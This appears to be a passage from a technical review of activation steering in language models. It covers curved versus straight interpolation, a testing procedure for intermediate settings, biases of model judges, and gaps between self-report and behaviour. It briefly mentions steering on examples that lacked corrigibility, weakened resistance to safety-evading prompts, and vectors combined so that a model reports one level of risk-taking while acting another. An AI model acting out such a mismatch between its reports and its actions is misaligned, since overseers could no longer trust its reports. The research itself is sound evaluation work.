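Some of the advantage of curved steering may also come from letting the direction depend on the current activation. When Raval and colleagues divided the examples that lacked corrigibility into clusters, each cluster had its own best steering direction, far from the overall one. Methods such as K-Steering also adapt the direction to the current activation, but without trying to follow the activation manifold.

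Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 example conversations per behaviour, while earlier work used datasets of 200 to 300. The conversion also adds computation at every token. They tested only models with 4 billion weights or fewer.

### When a straight vector is enough

Computing a straight vector takes only two averages and one subtraction, and using it adds almost no computation. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a curved method but describes the assumption of straight directions as surprisingly robust for many tasks. Straight and curved paths performed about equally well on the pairs of characters where Xu and colleagues expected little curvature. Raval and colleagues found the same on artificial data with low curvature, but straight steering became much worse when the curvature was high.

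The distance between the endpoints matters as much as the curvature. For the weekday circle discussed earlier, the table shows how far the midpoint of a straight line between two days lies from the circle, and how much longer the arc is than the line.

| Days apart | Gap between midpoint and circle | Arc length ÷ line length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday to Tuesday) | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| 2 (Monday to Wednesday) | 0.38 | 1.15 |
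| 3 (Monday to Thursday) | 0.78 | 1.38 |

The straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the circle. Researchers use the same ratio to decide whether a curved method is worthwhile. Xu and colleagues recommend one when the ratio exceeds 1.2, as it did for about 60% of random pairs of characters. However, their ratio also depends on the extra weight they give to unusual directions.

A straight line can miss the intermediate states even when the ratio is low. The line from Monday to Thursday, for example, misses the days in between at a ratio of only 1.38. Choi and Weber found that most pairs of emotions had ratios between 1.00 and 1.80 in one model and between 0.80 and 1.42 in another, and concluded that the space is almost flat and that straight-line methods remain usable. But they measured distance by how accurately a classifier could tell two emotions apart, not by lengths in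 activation space, which is why some ratios are below 1. Their ratios are therefore weak evidence on whether a particular midpoint will work.

A compromise is to replace one long line with several short ones. Someone with activations for five levels of a trait can interpolate between neighbouring levels, which keeps each step close to the curve without having to fit it. Xu and colleagues tested their chain of characters in Llama without the smoothing. The similarity between replies rose from 0.58 for a straight line to 0.67, most of the way to the 0.72 of the smoothed curve. The share of trait changes in the right direction rose only from 52% to 58%, compared with 69% for the smoothed curve. Short steps recover part of the benefit, but each one needs its own prompt or examples, and for a character trait someone has to decide what the levels are.

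## Testing an intermediate setting before relying on it

Equal steps in the interpolation coefficient don't guarantee equal steps in behaviour, so anyone who wants to rely on an intermediate setting has to test it on the task they will use it for.

### A procedure

1. Decide whether success means graded, mixed or combined behaviour. For graded behaviour, choose the range of scores that counts as intermediate, such as 40 to 60 out of 100, before generating any text.
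2. Test both endpoints and the unmodified model.
3. Sweep the coefficient from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Wherever the scores jump, add steps of 0.01 or 0.02.
4. Generate about 50 outputs per setting, at the temperature the finished system will use.
5. Score every output for the target trait, coherence, and any traits that should not change.
6. Check the order of the average scores, their spacing, and the spread of individual scores at each setting.
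7. Choose a setting, then repeat the test on new prompts and in conversations of several turns.
8. Run the same test on a plain prompt that asks for the intermediate level.

Endpoints need testing because they can fail unexpectedly. For example, the prompt that described Claude as warm lowered its warmth score. With steering vectors, a random vector of the same length is a useful control, since any push may change the output somewhat. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used eight random vectors per model and counted an effect only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average.

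Rare extremes are easy to miss with few samples. If 10% of the outputs at a setting are extreme, a set of 10 samples will contain none of them about 35% of the time, compared with about 0.5% of the time for a set of 50. Greedy decoding can't reveal this variation.

Spacing is easy to check against a straight line between the endpoints. If the endpoints average 10 and 90, even spacing would give 30 at α = 0.25. A measured average of 14 would be 16 points below the line, even if all the averages were in the right order.

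The success rate should be calculated over all outputs, including incoherent ones. If 40 of 100 outputs are gibberish and the other 60 score near the target of 50, leaving out the gibberish makes a setting that fails 40% of the time look perfect. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) counts unreadable outputs against a steering method and accepts a range of strengths only if the average and highest shares of such outputs are both below 1%.

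Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured a broad set of traits that steering should not change: fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to prompts that try to get around safety training. In two Gemma 2 models, side effects generally grew with steering strength. With non-English prompts, the target concept often remained as strong, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent. A setting that works on the original prompts may therefore have worse side effects on unfamiliar ones.

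A plain prompt also belongs in the test, because in their results any activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects. This comparison was about strong expression, so a prompt may still be worse at moderate levels.

### Two methods with the same average

In an invented example, two methods each generate 20 replies at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a reader scores the generosity of every reply from 0 to 100. For both methods, the average scores are 5, 27.5, 50, 72.5 and 95.

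With method A, half of the replies at each setting score 3 points above that setting's average and half score 3 points below. With method B, every reply scores either 5 or 95, and only the proportions change between settings. At α = 0.25, 15 replies score 5 and five score 95. At the midpoint, there are ten of each.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at the midpoint | 50 | 50 |
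| Rise in the average from α = 0 to 1 (slope) | 90 | 90 |
| Rank correlation between α and average score | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation at the midpoint | 3 | 45 |
| Share of midpoint replies scoring 40 to 60 | 100% | 0% |

Methods A and B have the same average, slope and rank correlation, although A is graded and B is mixed. Only the last two measures differ between them. A rank correlation calculated from individual replies would differ, at 0.98 for A and 0.71 for B, but graded replies with a lot of random variation could also give 0.71.

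The standard deviation isn't enough by itself either. If half the replies scored 30 and half scored 70, it would be only 20, yet no reply would score between 40 and 60. A plot of the individual scores shows such gaps.

It also helps to calculate the spread separately for each prompt. Suppose method B's midpoint replies came from two prompts, one that always gave 5 and one that always gave 95. Each prompt would have a standard deviation of 0, and the problem would be that they switch at different coefficients. If both extremes came from the same prompt, adjusting its coefficient would change their proportions without producing moderate replies.

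Long replies need a score for each paragraph, because a single score can hide shifts between extremes. A reply that is selfish in one paragraph and generous in the next might score 50 overall. For combined behaviour, the share of replies that show both traits matters most. If half of the replies are generous and half are formal, the share with both could be anything from 0% to 50%.

### Errors by model judges

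Most of these scores come from another language model, which can make systematic mistakes, such as letting a text's position affect its rating. Labroo and colleagues first asked a judge to rank all five texts at once. In one setting, the judge ranked the first text lowest in 72.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance, so they switched to comparing pairs in both orders.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows this for three judges that compared summaries in both orders. The table gives the number of pairs for which a judge chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different summary when the order changed.

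| Judge | Chose the first position twice | Chose the second position twice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 |

Averaging the two orders turns these cases into ties, which loses information but doesn't favour either text.

*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier research finding that LLM judges agree with people better when they compare two texts than when they score one. However, comparisons only show how texts rank, so a full test also needs numerical scores.

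*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided extreme scores and favoured the centre of the scale, so a score of 50 could mean that the text is moderate or that the judge is unsure. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a check that reverses the scale, so that the highest number means the least of the trait, then converts the scores back and compares them with the originals. This can expose a preference for high or low numbers, but not for the centre, because 50 remains 50 when the scale is reversed. A tester can detect a preference for the centre by including texts that people have already rated as extreme or moderate.

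Judges also agree only moderately with people. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, three of the researchers rated 126 outputs, and the agreement between the judge and the human ratings was 0.41 on a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters would agree on 20% of texts by chance, a kappa of 0.41 means that they actually agree on about 53%.

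Averages can stay nearly the same despite this much disagreement. A second judge in the same study gave average slopes within 0.03 of the first judge's, both for blended predictions and for numeric instructions. The spread of scores is more sensitive, because random scoring errors add to it. If method A's replies had a true standard deviation of 3 and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 15, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 15.3, and only about half would fall between 40 and 60. Averaging several scores for each reply reduces the random part of the judge's error.

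Using several judges does not remove the mistakes they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a reply's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also matched the model's answers about itself in a way that human ratings did not. Agreement between a judge and a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

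### What questionnaires measure

A personality questionnaire records what a model reports about itself, which may not match how it behaves. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 11 models. Three of the tasks were a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of sycophancy and a test of honesty about confidence. In each, even the Big Five trait most strongly correlated with behaviour had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

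Questions about the specific task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully, predicted behaviour better than general questions, such as whether it is cautious. The correlations were 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty, but the questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the model could have been following its own earlier answers. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. Persona prompts made the questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

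The gap also appears when the same vector steers the model on both the questionnaire and the task. In the steering study with random controls, Kocielnik and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on the card game and on a game where the player pumps up a balloon without bursting it. The table shows how often different kinds of vector had a clear effect. Each case is one combination of method, model and test.

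| Source of the vector | Effect on self-reports | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 31 of 40 cases | 0 of 40 cases |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 cases |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 cases | 11 of 16 cases |

A vector from personality descriptions could therefore produce a moderate questionnaire score without changing the model's choices. Stronger steering didn't solve this. Vectors from the model's own choices had large effects but kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other game. Much of the instruction vectors' effect came from superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. Without those cues, they kept 32% of their effect on choices.

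The researchers could even combine two vectors so that the model reported more willingness to take risks but took fewer, or the reverse. Depending on the model, this worked for 69% to 89% of the combinations they designed for it. These results cover only risk-taking, but they are a strong reason to test a model's decisions directly when those are what matter.

### Ratings and choices in games

Even a rating of the model's reply in the task itself can fail to match the decision the model makes. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B with vectors for altruism and forgiveness. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how strongly each reply showed the trait and, separately, to extract the decision, such as the number of dollars given away.

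In the dictator game, the amount the model gave away and its altruism ratings rose together. On average, it gave away $15 of its $100 without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or betrays the other, the average rating rose mainly because the model cooperated more often, so its behaviour was a mix of cooperation and betrayal.

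The link was weaker in a game where the model had previously cost another player $100 and could offer compensation. Between strengths of 0 and 5, the altruism rating tripled but the amount offered rose by only 50%. The rating would therefore be a misleading guide to the amount offered when choosing a halfway setting.

With the forgiveness vector, ratings and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. In one game, the model could send money to a player who had previously kept everything. Stronger steering made its replies sound more forgiving, but it sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious amount of around $30, which the judge rated as highly forgiving. Without steering, it more often sympathised with the other player and focused on the possible gains from investing. A small payment could be seen as unforgiving or just careful, but anyone simulating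 how much people send would need to measure the amount rather than rely on the rating.

The experiment also shows why both directions need testing. Subtracting the altruism vector made the model's choices slightly more selfish at strengths down to −2. Beyond that, the model began to offer more money again in the dictator game and a bargaining game, so subtraction did not provide a reliable selfish endpoint.

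Sun and Zhang tested only one model, in games without real repeated play, and reported the gifts only as averages. The same judge selected the examples for the vectors and rated the replies, so the ratings may partly reflect how that judge classifies each trait.

### Locating a model between two anchors

Interpolation can also serve as a measurement. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, estimate a model's usual personality by locating it between two prompted extremes, or anchors:

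1. Generate replies under prompts that bring out a trait and prompts that suppress it, and have a judge score both sets from 0 to 100.
2. Average the activations for each set, and for a third set of replies under a neutral prompt.
3. Find the point on the line between the two anchors that is closest to the neutral average.
4. Convert its position into a score between the two anchor scores.

As formulas:

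position = [(neutral − low) · (high − low)] ÷ [(high − low) · (high − low)]

score = low score + position × (high score − low score)

If the position is below 0 or above 1, the method sets it to 0 or 1.

Suppose the low anchor is at (0, 0), the high anchor at (4, 0) and the neutral average at (1, 3). The neutral average's position along the line from the low anchor to the high anchor is (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) ÷ (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. If the anchor replies score 10 and 90, the estimated trait score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30. The neutral average is 3 units from the line, and the anchors are only 4 units apart, but the distance from the line doesn't affect the estimate.

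The estimates are very stable. Across ten sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's extraversion score had a standard deviation of 2.5 under this method, compared with 15.3 when a judge scored the replies directly and 10.5 and 12.8 on two questionnaires. But stable estimates may still be inaccurate. For neuroticism in Llama 3 8B, the method gave an average of 32, while direct scoring of replies gave 12. Ma and colleagues claim only that their method reduces variation, not that its absolute scores are correct.

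The method assumes that equal steps between the anchors' activations produce equal steps in the trait score, which is the assumption a test of an intermediate setting should check. If a program replaces the activations with the midpoint of the two anchors and then applies this formula to them, the position will always be 0.5, even if the text is still at one extreme. The method may be useful for tracking changes in a model's default personality, but it can't show that a blend produces intermediate behaviour.

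### Common problems and what to try

The remedies in this table come from the earlier tests of individual methods and from the problems with scoring. Each remedy needs a new test, because fixing one problem can cause another.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An endpoint doesn't show the intended behaviour | The prompt or vector doesn't produce it in this model | Rewrite the prompt, or extract the vector from other examples or another layer |
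| The output hardly changes, then jumps | There is a boundary between stable regions, or the steps are too large | Use smaller steps near the jump, blend at a later layer, or interpolate between neighbouring levels |
| The average is right but few outputs are moderate | The endpoints rule out moderate answers, or the first words commit the reply | Use less extreme endpoints, average log-probabilities, or keep the best of several replies |
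| The text becomes repetitive or incoherent | The steering is too strong for the layer or for the number of tokens | Reduce the strength, or steer fewer layers or tokens |
| Another trait changes too | The vectors overlap, or the model links the traits | Tune the strengths together, or find examples that separate the traits |
| The setting works on some prompts but not others | The prompts start from different activations | Move activations to a target level instead of adding a fixed amount |
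| The behaviour drifts during a conversation | New messages and earlier replies change the starting point | Test later turns, and set a minimum and maximum level |
| Ratings change but decisions don't | The setting affects wording more than choices | Measure the decisions, and extract the vector from choices in the same task |
| The judge reports moderate outputs but people disagree | The judge favours the centre of the scale | Add texts of known intensity and have people rate the midpoint outputs |
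| A plain prompt works equally well | The model already follows the requested level | Use the prompt, which is simpler and needs no access to the model's internals |
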